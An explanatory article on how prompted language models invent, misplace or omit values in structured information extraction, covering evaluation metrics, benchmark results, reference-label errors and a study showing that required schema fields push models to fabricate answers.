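# Hallucination and prompt sensitivity in structured information extraction with prompted language models

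## Structured extraction by prompting and its two failures

Structured extraction turns free text into a record with named fields. For example, it can turn a court ruling into a row of percentages and amounts, or a hospital note into a list of findings. Many organisations now do this work with large language models, which are programs trained to continue text, and steer them with a prompt, a written description of the task. Two failures make the records unreliable. The model may fill a field with content that is not in the document, which is usually called hallucination. Rewording the prompt may also change the record even when the document and the model stay the same, which is called prompt sensitivity.

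### The extraction tasks

The survey *Large Language Models for Generative Information Extraction* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the three classic tasks with one sentence: "In 1997, Steve Jobs returned as CEO of Apple." Named entity recognition finds the names and gives each a type, so Steve Jobs is a person and Apple an organisation. Relation extraction links entities, usually as a triple such as (Steve Jobs, Work For, Apple). Event extraction finds the word that signals an event, here "returned", and the participants and their roles, with Jobs as employee and Apple as employer. Researchers define these tasks more or less strictly. Some relation extraction studies supply the two entities and test only the link between them, while others count an answer as correct only if the link, both stretches of text and both entity types are right. Scores for "relation extraction" from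 two papers may therefore measure different things.

Schema filling instead starts from a schema, which defines a record's fields, their types and their allowed values. The model has to fill those fields from a whole document. Developers usually write both schema and record in JSON, a plain-text notation for field names and their values. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for filling schemas from PDF files, includes a financial-reporting schema with 369 fields. Its results show that valid JSON can still hold wrong values.

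Often the document has no answer for some field. The correct output for such an absent field is null or another escape value that lets the model decline to answer. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) uses a schema for hospital discharge summaries with 17 flags that take "yes", "no" or "not documented". A flag is "no" if the note explicitly rules the finding out and "not documented" if the note doesn't mention it. A schema with only "yes" and "no" would merge these two cases.

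### From prompt to record

One older approach to extraction goes through a sentence and tags each word, for instance as the beginning, inside or end of an entity. A language model writes the record out, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Xu and colleagues express this as a probability. If $X$ is the document, $P$ the prompt and $Y$ the record, made up of tokens $y_1$ to $y_m$, then

$$p_\theta(Y \mid X, P) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p_\theta(y_i \mid X, P, y_{<i})$$

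where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training has set. Each new token depends on the document, the prompt and the part of the record already written. Nothing in the formula limits $y_i$ to words that occur in $X$. That freedom is useful, since it allows a model to turn "twelve per cent" into 12. It also allows a model to write a number that appears nowhere in the document.

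Extraction prompts have kept much the same layout for several years. The prompts in *An Empirical Study on Information Extraction using Large Language Models* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2024) contain a task instruction, the list of possible labels, a description of the output format, worked examples and the input text. *LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text* (2026) uses nearly the same parts and adds a description of the application. The prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Schema-Constrained Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) starts with instructions to return only JSON and to leave out any observation that the transcript does not support. It then gives the schema, a few transcripts with their correct records, and the new transcript. Worked examples like these are called demonstrations, and a prompt is few-shot if it includes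 several and zero-shot if it includes none.

The model returns a string of text, which another program must parse by finding the fields, checking their types and converting values such as "3,000,000" into numbers. The parser can fail if the model adds a sentence of explanation, even when every value is correct.

### Prompt tuning and fine-tuning

The term "prompt-tuned" covers several practices that have one thing in common. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed, and only the prompt $P$ changes.

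In the simplest case, a person writes the prompt, tries it on some documents and revises it. In automatic search, a program proposes wordings, scores them and keeps the best. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early method in which a language model generates candidate instructions. The selected instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 tasks of one test collection. Newer optimisers make more use of errors. *GEPA* (2025) describes one in which a model examines sample runs, diagnoses in words what went wrong, and proposes and tests a revised prompt.

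*Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (Chuang, Mody and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to dental notes, which could not leave the institution. Each small model drafted its own instruction for each of 19 entity types, checked it against criteria such as completeness, tested it on labelled sentences and revised it for up to five rounds. The researchers generated 20 candidate instructions per entity type this way and kept at most three. The prompts that such a search produces are still ordinary text that a person can read and edit.

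A language model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. A soft prompt is a short sequence of extra vectors, rather than text, placed before the input's vectors. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) trained only these extra vectors on labelled examples. For their largest model, a five-token soft prompt had 20,480 trainable numbers, compared with 11 billion for retraining the model itself. The learned vectors correspond to no particular words, and the researchers could interpret little in them beyond the class labels they had used to initialise some prompts. Training a soft prompt requires computing how each of its numbers affects the model's error, which customers who have only a vendor's text interface generally cannot do. The paper uses "prompt tuning" only for soft prompts, but in the broader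 sense a prompt-tuned model is any model with fixed weights whose behaviour depends on a prompt that someone has written, searched for or learned.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes $\theta$. The developer collects pairs of input text and correct record, and training adjusts the weights to make the correct record more probable given the text. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so it produces another full-sized model for each task. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two much smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$. The layer then computes with $W_0 + BA$. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this cut the number of trainable values by a factor of up to 10,000.

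A fine-tuned model still receives a prompt. Chuang and colleagues searched for prompts first, then fine-tuned the most promising models with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at lower precision to save memory.

### One ruling, three kinds of error

A made-up ruling on a traffic accident reads, "The expert assessed a physical disability of 12%. The court awards 3,000,000 pesos for it and 800,000 pesos for moral damage." The schema has five fields. *The impact of LLaMA fine tuning on hallucinations for name entity extraction* (Vargas, González Coene and colleagues, 2025) extracted the same five from real Argentine rulings. The made-up ruling does not mention psychological harm, so both psychological fields should be null. The table shows the correct record beside three faulty ones.

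| Field | Correct | Invented value | Misplaced value | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical disability (%) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Physical compensation (pesos) | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Psychological disability (%) | null | **10** | null | null |
| Psychological compensation (pesos) | null | null | **800,000** | null |
| Moral damage (pesos) | 800,000 | 800,000 | **null** | **null** |

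An invented value is one that the document does not support, even if it is true. A medical report could record that the plaintiff has a psychological disability of 10%, but the value would still be invented because this ruling does not support it. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, distinguish output that contradicts its source from output that adds to it, and they note that additions are often factually accurate. Invented values can be of either kind. A physical disability of 21% would contradict the ruling, while the psychological disability of 10% adds to it.

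A misplaced value appears in the document, but the model has put it in the wrong field. A check that only searches the ruling for "800,000" will therefore pass the faulty record. An omission is a value that the document contains but the record lacks.

*Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* compared a model with human reviewers who collect data from health studies. The model's most common error was entering "not specified" for information that the study did report. When it inserted wrong data, the data mostly came from elsewhere in the same paper. For example, it entered the sample size at the start of a trial as the sample size at follow-up. Outright fabrication was rare. This evidence covers only one customised chatbot and two reviews, but it is a reason not to call every wrong value a hallucination.

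Precision, recall and F1 summarise such errors in numbers. A true positive (TP) is a correct value in the correct field, a false positive (FP) is a value that should not be where it is, and a false negative (FN) is a correct value missing from its field. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

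Precision is the share of extracted values that are correct, recall is the share of the document's values that the record captures, and F1 is high only when both are. The record with the invented 10% disability has four values, three of them correct, and omits nothing, so its precision is 0.75, its recall 1 and its F1 about 0.86. The record with the omission has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.80. The misplaced amount counts twice, as a false positive under psychological compensation and a false negative under moral damage, so all three scores fall to 0.67. Correct nulls are not counted. The record with the invented disability therefore has a higher F1 than the one with the omission, although an insurer might well prefer the omission.

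### The same ruling under another wording

Suppose someone writes two prompts to request the same record. The first reads "Fill in the five fields and write null where the ruling gives no value", and the second reads "For each type of disability, state the percentage and the amount awarded, then state the moral damage". A model might return the correct record for the first prompt but wrongly put 800,000 pesos under psychological compensation for the second.

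Murin compared prompts that expressed the same schema in different ways, using real hospital notes. One prompt described the task in continuous prose, another instructed the model to quote relevant passages before filling the fields, and a questionnaire asked a narrow question for each field. Wording can also affect quality considerably. In *Improving Information Extraction with Learned Queries*, Sharif, Vosoughi and Singh (2026) found that better extraction questions alone raised F1 by about 18.6 points across four clinical benchmarks and five models, more than a larger extraction model did.

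Invention and prompt sensitivity can occur separately. A model that returns an invented psychological disability of 10% under every wording is consistent but wrong each time. Output can also vary with the wording when the model has invented nothing. Suppose the ruling went on to say that the court itself set the physical disability at 10%. One wording might then produce the expert's 12% and another the court's 10%. Both figures are in the document, and the schema's single field, "physical disability percentage", does not specify whose figure to record. Vargas and colleagues met this difficulty in real rulings, where figures from the arguments or from other cases appear alongside the final decision.

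The two failures also need different measurements. A researcher can detect prompt sensitivity without knowing the right answers by comparing the outputs of several prompts, as Murin did, but finding an invented value requires checking the output against the document.

### Who relies on the records

The users are mostly people who want to avoid reading every document themselves. Researchers who pool the results of many studies extract data from papers, as in *What level of automation is “good enough”?* (2026), and engineers collect design parameters the same way, as in *Information Extraction of Nested Complex Structure of Quantum Cascade Lasers* (2026). Insurers and law firms use court records to estimate costs and to decide whether to settle. Vargas and colleagues computed a "point value" from their five fields, an estimate of what judges award per percentage point of disability:

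$$PV = \frac{\text{psychological compensation}}{\text{psychological \%}} + \frac{\text{physical compensation} + \text{moral damage}}{\text{physical \%}}$$

In the example ruling, only the physical term applies, so the point value is 3,800,000 / 12, or about 316,700 pesos. If a model invented a psychological disability of 10% and a corresponding award of 1,000,000 pesos, the point value would rise by 100,000 pesos, almost a third. The automatic procedure processed a year of rulings in about half an hour of computing, while an experienced lawyer had needed more than a week for each month's rulings. Few users will reread the rulings to catch such errors, because that would use up the time saved.

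The false 10% would not attract attention, because it has the right type and lies in the ordinary range. Nine in ten of the rulings in that study involved a disability below 30%. Usman (2026) points out in *PhantomFill* that a required category field is worse, because it leaves no room for a hedge and an invented category looks like any other. Vargas and colleagues found the model's own confidence to be little help, since no threshold of token probability separated right extractions from wrong ones.

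Human review catches many such errors but far from all. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people emissions tables from company reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of the errors that changed digits, about 77% of those that took a real value from the wrong cell (misplacement), and only 31% of those that required applying the rules for what counts as a valid figure. They made fewer corrections when they had to type in the right value for each one they rejected. These conditions were favourable because the value and a single table were on the same screen, whereas a reviewer has to read all of a long ruling to establish that it does not mention psychological disability.

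## How invented values are counted

Suppose a model reads the traffic-accident ruling and returns the record in the "Output" column below. The record has two errors. The psychological disability of 10% is invented. The 3,000,000 pesos listed for moral damage is misplaced, because it is the award for the physical disability, and the correct 800,000 is missing.

| Field | Correct | Output | Compared with the correct record | Searched for in the ruling |
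|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical disability (%) | 12 | 12 | right | found |
| Physical compensation (pesos) | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 | right | found |
| Psychological disability (%) | null | **10** | wrong | not found |
| Psychological compensation (pesos) | null | null | right | nothing to search for |
| Moral damage (pesos) | 800,000 | **3,000,000** | wrong | found |

Schema validity is 100%, since the output parses and every field has an allowed type. Value accuracy, the share of fields that match the correct record, is 3/5. The model filled one of the two absent fields, a rate of 1/2. If the evaluator ignores nulls, precision is 2/4 because two of the four extracted values are right, recall is 2/3 because the ruling contains three values, and F1 is 0.57. Only the rate for absent fields isolates the invented 10%, because accuracy and F1 also count the misplaced sum as an error.

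### Searching the document for each value

A text search doesn't need a correct record, so an evaluator can run it on any number of documents. In the example, it flags the 10 but misses the misplaced 3,000,000. It can also miss an invented value that happens to appear elsewhere in the document. A forty-page ruling, for instance, probably contains a "10" in a date or an article number.

The search also rejects correct values. If a ruling gives a date as "3 March 2024" and the schema requires 2024-03-03, the search finds nothing. A program can convert common date formats before comparing, but inferred categories are harder. If a hospital note says that a patient "denies chest pain", the correct entry for the chest pain flag is "no", which may not appear in the note. On a schema with many such flags, like Murin's, the share of unmatched values would greatly overstate how many were invented.

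### Absent fields

An evaluator can separate invention from omission by comparing the output with a correct record. Contextual AI's *ExtractBench*, from February 2026, distinguishes between fields that hold a value, fields that hold an explicit null, and fields that are missing from the output. A missing field is an omission if the correct record has a value for it, and a value is a hallucination if the correct record has null. If both have a value but the values differ, it is an accuracy error. In the example, the 10% is a hallucination and the moral damage is an accuracy error.

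These labels depend only on the correct record, not on the document. If a model copies the 800,000 pesos for moral damage from the ruling but puts the sum under psychological compensation, the error is therefore counted as a hallucination, whereas a made-up moral damage of 650,000 pesos is counted only as an accuracy error. Also searching the document for each wrong value would separate most such cases, since a value that doesn't appear there is probably invented and one that does is probably misplaced.

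An unrelated benchmark with the same name appeared in July 2026. LlamaIndex, a company that sells document-extraction software, built its *ExtractBench* around a single score that credits a correct null like any other correct value and treats a missing field as null. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench Pro*, a harder successor from the same company, write the score as

$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{M+G}$$

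where $C$ is the number of correct fields, $M$ the number of fields in the output and $G$ the number in the correct record, nulls included. The example record has $C = 3$ and $M = G = 5$, so it scores 0.60. Under this rule an invented value costs exactly as much as an omitted one. Precision and recall differ only for lists of records, where surplus records lower precision and lost ones lower recall. On a flat form, the score cannot distinguish a model that leaves too many fields blank from one that fills too many.

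Crediting nulls also rewards a model that extracts nothing. A record made up entirely of nulls would score 0.40 on the ruling, but its F1 over non-null values would be 0. On a form with 100 fields, 90 of them blank, an all-null record would score 0.90. If nulls are ignored, however, the model gets no credit for leaving those 90 fields blank. An evaluator who wants to know how often a model invents values therefore needs to measure separately the share of absent fields that the model fills in.

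Some rates that carry the name "hallucination" are broader. *EviBench* (2026), a benchmark on product information, uses

$$HR = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i \in V} \mathbf{1}[u_i \vee s_i \vee w_i]$$

Here $V$ is the set of outputs that fit the schema. The term for output $i$ is 1 if the model answered where it should have abstained ($u_i$), cited a source it did not have ($s_i$) or gave a wrong value ($w_i$), and 0 otherwise. Several violations in one output count once. If the example ruling were one such output, it would count as one hallucination, the same as a record whose only fault was the misplaced sum. The formula leaves out invalid outputs, so a model that breaks the format on the hardest documents may seem to hallucinate less. For this reason, *EviBench* also reports the share of valid outputs.

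All these counts require a program that can recognise a null. Models often write "not available" or "the context does not contain this information" in a text field, and a naive comparison counts such a phrase as an invented value. *A Multi-Layer Reference-Free Completeness Framework for Retrieval Tuning in ESG KPI Extraction* (2026), on extracting sustainability figures, describes a detector that treats four kinds of response as null: error messages from the software, empty strings and tokens such as "n/a", JSON objects containing only such tokens, and phrases that match any of 20 refusal patterns. Decisions about what to count as null changed which configuration of the extraction system scored best.

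Precision for a single field can reveal overfilling, which recall does not measure. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test on images of bank cheques, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 99% of the dates but returned 686 wrong dates alongside 304 correct ones, a precision of 0.31. These numbers show that the model extracted too many dates, but not whether the extra ones came from elsewhere on the cheque or were invented.

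Evaluators can avoid most of these difficulties by choosing documents that contain no answer. In one of Usman's test items, the body of a customer-call record reads "call audio not transcribed", while the schema has fields for the customer's sentiment, main complaints and a representative quote. Any content in those fields is invented, so nobody has to judge whether the document supports it. This method gives a clean count for empty documents, but it does not measure how often a model invents a value when a document lacks only one field, which is the more common situation in practice.

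### Human and model judges

Exact comparison with a correct record counts harmless differences in wording as errors. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) describes one model that scored zero for writing "First of December" where the correct record had "December 1st", and another that scored zero for leaving the prefix "ISBN:" off a book number. Errors that a user would care about got the same score. One model changed a target age group of "15 to 35 years" to "25 to 35", and another turned a "country music artist" into an "American country music artist" without support in the source.

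A language model acting as a judge can tell these cases apart. In Contextual AI's *ExtractBench*, the schema specifies how to score each field. Identifiers must match exactly, amounts may differ by 0.1%, and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decides whether two pieces of free text mean the same thing. It also pairs up the entries of lists, so that a different order doesn't make every entry count as wrong. Unpaired entries in the output count as possible hallucinations. However, the judge can make mistakes, and a different judge might produce different scores.

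LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench* scores outputs with a program, not a model judge. The program pairs list entries to minimise the number of mismatched fields, converts dates to one format and normalises spaces. Apart from some declared exceptions, everything else must match exactly, so the text "1,000" does not match the number 1000. The same output always gets the same score, but some of the errors counted are only differences in format.

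Human judges disagree too. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026) asked three lung specialists to answer ten yes-or-no questions about each of 100 clinic notes. The doctors worked separately, without seeing the models' answers, and then agreed on a consensus. Their own accuracy against that consensus was 96.2%, which may be too high because they wrote the consensus themselves. Seven of the 12 models, all from 2025 or earlier, did about as well. Because the doctors' own answers varied, an evaluator cannot conclude much from a difference of one or two percentage points between models. The study also could not count how often models filled in fields for information missing from the notes, because "no" also covered findings that the note did not mention in at least some of the questions.

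### Benchmark results

Singh and colleagues tested 21 models on Wikipedia passages, PDF pages and recorded meetings. Every model received the pages and meetings as text transcripts, so the image and audio scores do not measure vision or hearing. Each record came with a question and a schema, and the researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. Value accuracy was the share of values in the correct record that the output matched exactly, in the same position.

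| Source | Records | Average length (tokens) | Best value accuracy | Model | That model's schema validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 5,000 | 919 | 83.0% | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% |
| Images, as text | 209 | 527 | 67.2% | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% |
| Audio, as text | 115 | 7,373 | 23.7% | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.0% |

On text, schema validity was near-perfect for most models, with a median of 97.5%, but even the most accurate model got every value right in only 52.6% of records. Forcing the output to fit the schema hardly changed value accuracy.

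Singh and colleagues call the gap between validity and accuracy a form of hallucination, but the gap also includes omissions, misplaced values, paraphrases and correct list entries in a different order. An output that breaks the schema scores zero on every value, which matters more for images and audio because many models broke the schema more often there. On text, an output also scores zero if its fields and list positions differ too much from those of the correct record. For example, an output with five correct values and one invented list entry would score zero. Under a measure that gives partial credit for shared words, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 46.4% on audio, about twice its value accuracy of 23.7%. The lower figure therefore does not mean that the model invented three-quarters of the values.

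Newer models have changed these figures little. By late July 2026, Interfaze's *Structured Output Benchmark (SOB) Leaderboard* covered 29 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The best value accuracy on text had risen to 84.5%, achieved by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best results on images and audio were unchanged. Interfaze, which made the benchmark, includes its own model in the ranking.

Contextual AI's *ExtractBench* produced far lower scores, mostly because the models failed to return usable output. It pairs 35 PDF documents with five schemas and was tested on six models from late 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On the financial-reporting schema, which has 369 fields, no model produced a valid record for any of the seven documents. Over all documents, 51% of outputs were valid and only 4.6% of fields passed. The financial-reporting schema accounts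 for 84% of all the fields scored, and without it 28% passed. Among valid outputs, 72.9% of fields were right, but those outputs came disproportionately from the easier documents. For sports results, 90% of outputs were valid but only 12.5% of fields passed, partly because the scoring penalised whole lists for errors in their structure.

Later systems have largely overcome the failure on large schemas. LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench* covers 370 business documents totaling 4,869 pages. Of these, 35 have schemas with more than 150 fields, and some tax forms have over 1,300. Codex with GPT-5.5, a coding agent that can write and run programs to inspect a document, returned a record for all 35 and scored 90.3%. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, a model that ran once per document without such tools, scored 87.8%. Other systems still rejected the largest schemas, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored zero. The documents differ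 from Contextual AI's, and many of the tax fields are blank, so correct nulls contribute to the high scores.

Long documents remained difficult for models that work in a single pass. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those of more than fifty. On the long documents, its precision was still 83.7%, but its recall was only 26.5%. The model had mostly stopped before the end of long lists, so its score fell because it omitted values, not because it invented them. Dense forms tend to produce the opposite error. When LlamaIndex announced a public leaderboard for the benchmark, it named invented values in blank fields as a typical failure on these forms, but the benchmark's combined score does not show how often they occur.

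LlamaIndex's own product ranked first, with 95.6% overall against 93.6% for Codex with GPT-5.5. The company also designed the benchmark and the scoring, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. Its later results were less favourable to it. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested newer systems on 100 synthetic documents. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 extracted 61 without error, Codex with GPT-6 Astra 59, and the company's best product 56. The researchers had chosen tasks that few or none of their trial systems could complete perfectly, so these numbers do not predict performance on ordinary invoices. They note that many systems now score above 95% on most existing benchmarks.

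Recent models' scores on a less artificial task are consistent with those findings. RISE, a research support group at the University of Basel, tests extraction from typed and handwritten minutes from the twentieth century. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.10, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 93.88 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.46. Two runs of Claude Sonnet 5.5 within about a week scored 92.04 and 25.39, so a result from a single run is weak evidence.

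Most records can contain an error even when the score per field is high. Goh and Mueller (2025), in *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, give the example of two records with three fields each and one wrong value, where five-sixths of the fields are right but only half of the records are. In their test on personal information, with 56 possible categories, GPT-5 got 97.9% of fields right but only 46% of records. The score per record is the more relevant measure for someone who needs error-free records.

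### Errors in the reference labels

Every comparison so far treats a record written by a person as correct. If that person missed a value, a model that finds it appears to have invented it. A model that correctly returns null can also appear to have omitted a value, because the person filled that field from outside knowledge.

Goh and Mueller found wrong or inconsistent labels in every public extraction benchmark they examined. In a set of financial texts, for example, the reference included certain items in some texts but omitted equivalent items in others. They repaired it partly by removing five ambiguous or overlapping fields and merging two others, so some of the "errors" had come from an unclear schema. Their company, Cleanlab, sells software that detects such mistakes, but Singh and colleagues also found errors in their own benchmark. They estimated from samples that about 3% of their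 text records still contained errors after review. That is much smaller than the gap between 83% and 100%, but larger than the half a point that separated their three best models on text. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models tested, had also written first drafts of those reference answers for people to edit.

LlamaIndex used several extraction systems to label its real business documents. Where all the systems agreed on a value, or that a field was blank, their answer became the provisional reference. Reviewers concentrated on the disagreements. This saves a lot of work, but if every system makes the same mistake, it can enter the reference and later count as a correct answer. For the scanned forms, where systems are most likely to invent values for blank fields, a person checked every field.

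*Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* (Nachbar, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of label errors. The study compared a model's output with a research database that hospital staff had filled in from German notes on prostate cancer patients. An expert checked the database entries for the ten test patients and found that about 7.5% needed correction, so even a perfect extractor would have scored only about 92.5% against the uncorrected database. The model, Llama 3.1 8B from 2024, is old and small, but the database errors do not depend on which model was tested.

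Nachbar and colleagues therefore did not treat every disagreement as the model's fault. They sorted results into six groups:

- both sides have the same value
- both have "unknown"
- the model has a value where the database has "unknown"
- the model has a value where the database is empty
- the database has a value where the model has "unknown"
- the two have different values

A simple count would treat the third and fourth groups as invented values. To check whether such values were invented, the researchers reread the notes for 24 cases in which the model had supplied a date for a fitness score and the database had none. In 23 of them, the notes contained the date, but staff had not entered it in the database.

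The model's dates were right in 14 of the 24 cases. In eight others it gave a wrong date although the notes contained the right one, and in one it gave a date although the notes had none. The remaining answer was 1 January 1901, the placeholder that the prompt had told the model to use when it found no date. Someone checking only the database would have counted all 24 dates as invented. The notes show that one was invented, but not whether the eight wrong dates were also invented or were taken from elsewhere in the notes.

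## Why models fill in values the document does not contain

Older extraction programs mostly marked passages in a document, so they could not invent a value. In *Beyond Exact Match*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) describe how developers in online retail extracted attributes such as brand, colour and size from product texts before language models took over. They treated the task as sequence labelling (tagging each word) or reading comprehension. In the traffic-accident ruling, a tagger would label "12%" and copy it into the record. It could still misplace or omit values by labelling the wrong words or overlooking the right ones, but if it labelled no words as psychological disability, that field would stay empty.

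When a language model reaches the psychological disability field, it has to write either null or a value. Suppose it gives null a probability of 0.4 and divides the remaining 0.6 among several numbers, none of them above 0.3. Software that always takes the most probable token will write null, but software that samples tokens according to their probabilities will write an invented percentage in about six runs in ten. Anything that raises the probability of a number relative to null makes invention more likely. The number may come from elsewhere in the document, from a demonstration in the prompt, or from the training data.

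A prompted language model generates new text even when it is asked to copy. *What Are the Facts?* (2025) used Gemini Flash 2.0 to copy the facts that courts had established in criminal cases. The copies occasionally differed from the opinions, particularly in special characters and uncommon legal terms, and the researchers removed these differences with a program that aligned each copy with the original text. A tagger only marks text in the document, so it would not have needed this correction, but it also could not return a category that a reader has to infer.

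### Required fields with no honest answer

Usman's *PhantomFill*, from July 2026, tests whether the output format alone can make a model invent values. Usman gave models documents that could not answer the question and changed only the form of the answer. Most of the documents were social-media posts with counts of likes and replies, for example 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. The model had to describe how people were reacting, in one of three formats:

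- **Free text:** two to four sentences of prose.
- **JSON with an escape value:** a schema in which every field accepts "insufficient_evidence" or null.
- **JSON with required fields:** a schema that asks for a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative reaction, with no escape value.

A program scored the JSON, counting any concrete claim about the reaction as invented, and another language model judged the prose. A second judge agreed with that model in 93% of cases, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.61. As a control, Usman added posts with three real replies that pointed the same way, and the judge flagged no invented content in the answers for those posts.

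Nine of the 13 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights, and four were commercial (GPT-5.5 and three Claude models). The table gives the percentage of outputs with invented content, sorted from lowest to highest by the percentage when an escape value was available. Each figure comes from 40 trials, except the two JSON figures for Claude Opus 4.8, which come from 53.

| Model | Free text | JSON with escape | JSON required |
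|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
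| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect of the format most clearly. It invented a reaction in one of 40 prose answers, in none of the forms with an escape value, and in all 40 required forms. Its answers in the other two formats show that it could recognise that the evidence was missing.

The nine open-weight models also invented reactions 100% of the time on the required form, but seven of them had done so in at least 88% of their prose answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented reactions in 98% of its prose answers and in slightly fewer of its JSON outputs. Only one of the 13 models went from almost never inventing reactions to always inventing them, although Usman's main claim is that the form itself causes hallucination.

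Even with the escape value available, eight of the nine open-weight models invented content in 92% to 100% of outputs. Gemma 4 26B used the escape value in 40% of trials, so Usman's description of all nine as ignoring it is too strong.

Models do use an escape label in some other tasks. In *Conservative Bias in Large Language Models*, Aguda, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested relation extraction on entity pairs whose reference label was "no relation" or an equivalent. The models had to choose from a fixed list that included this label. GPT-4 produced an unsupported relation in at most 0.06% of cases from financial reports, but in 14% to 15% of cases from news and web text. Llama 3.1 8B, which Usman also tested, chose "no relation" or another poorly fitting label in under 3% of the financial cases and in 75% to 100% of the others. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and some of the rates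 changed a lot with the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. Even so, the same model can use an escape label often in one task and hardly ever in another, so developers have to test the label on their own task.

#### Categories, lists and free strings

Usman repeated the experiment with 20 customer-support tickets whose calls nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 again invented nothing in prose or when it had an escape value. When the fields were required, all 20 forms counted as fabrications, although the model invented values for only 23 of the 60 fields. It chose a customer sentiment in all 20 forms and made up complaints in three. It never made up a quotation, writing "no quote available" instead. These results contradict Usman's summary that the model "quotes customers it never heard".

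Usman classes both lists and fixed categories as fields that leave no room for a remark about missing information. But a list of strings can hold such a remark, which may be why GPT-5.5 invented complaints in only three forms. The clearest risk is then a required category field with no escape value, such as "unknown". The model did not choose categories at random. It inferred that the customer was "frustrated" from a high priority and three earlier contacts. A support worker might make the same guess, but someone who later counts frustrated customers in the database cannot tell this guess from a complaint that a customer actually made.

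#### Constrained decoding and explicit instructions

When a developer only describes a schema in the prompt, the model can still answer in prose. Usman prevented this in five open-weight models with constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the schema. The models invented content in 98% to 100% of outputs when the schema had no escape value for missing information, and in 100% when it had one. None of the 200 outputs with an available escape value used it for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction.

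Twelve of these outputs used the escape value for a fourth field, the level of controversy, while giving concrete answers elsewhere. Usman takes this as evidence that the models detect the escape value but avoid it where using it would mean giving no answer. That evidence comes from only two models, since Qwen2.5 7B produced nine of the 12 outputs and Llama 3.1 8B produced the rest. The other three models never used the escape value. All five had also invented reactions in at least 82% of their prose answers, so a simpler explanation is that they usually failed to detect that the evidence was missing. Under either explanation, allowing the decoder to output an escape value did not lead these models to use it where it mattered.

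Instructing models not to guess had mixed results. Usman began the prompt with a sentence that forbade inferring sentiment and asked the model to say explicitly if there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the free-text task, this had cut fabrication from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference for GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or the two Gemma models. Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0% because it wrote null in every field, and Opus 4.8 did not fabricate with or without the instruction.

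Each model had only ten trials in this part of the experiment. If a model invents content in all ten, the 95% confidence interval for its rate of invention still extends down to about 72%. That is enough to show that the instruction was not a reliable fix for those four models, but not how much less effective it was than in prose, particularly because the prose figures come from a different version of the task.

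#### Refusals that break the schema

Haiku 4.5 has a rate of 0% on the required form because in all 40 trials it explained in prose why it could not answer instead of filling in the form. Opus 4.8 did the same in 39 of 53 trials. These answers are honest, but software that expects JSON will treat them as failures.

The fabrication rate depends heavily on how refusals are scored. Usman counts a refusal as an output without fabrication, which gives Opus 4.8 a rate of 13% (seven of 53). Excluding the 39 prose refusals, as *EviBench* does with invalid outputs, would raise that rate to 50% (seven of 14) and leave Haiku 4.5 with no rate.

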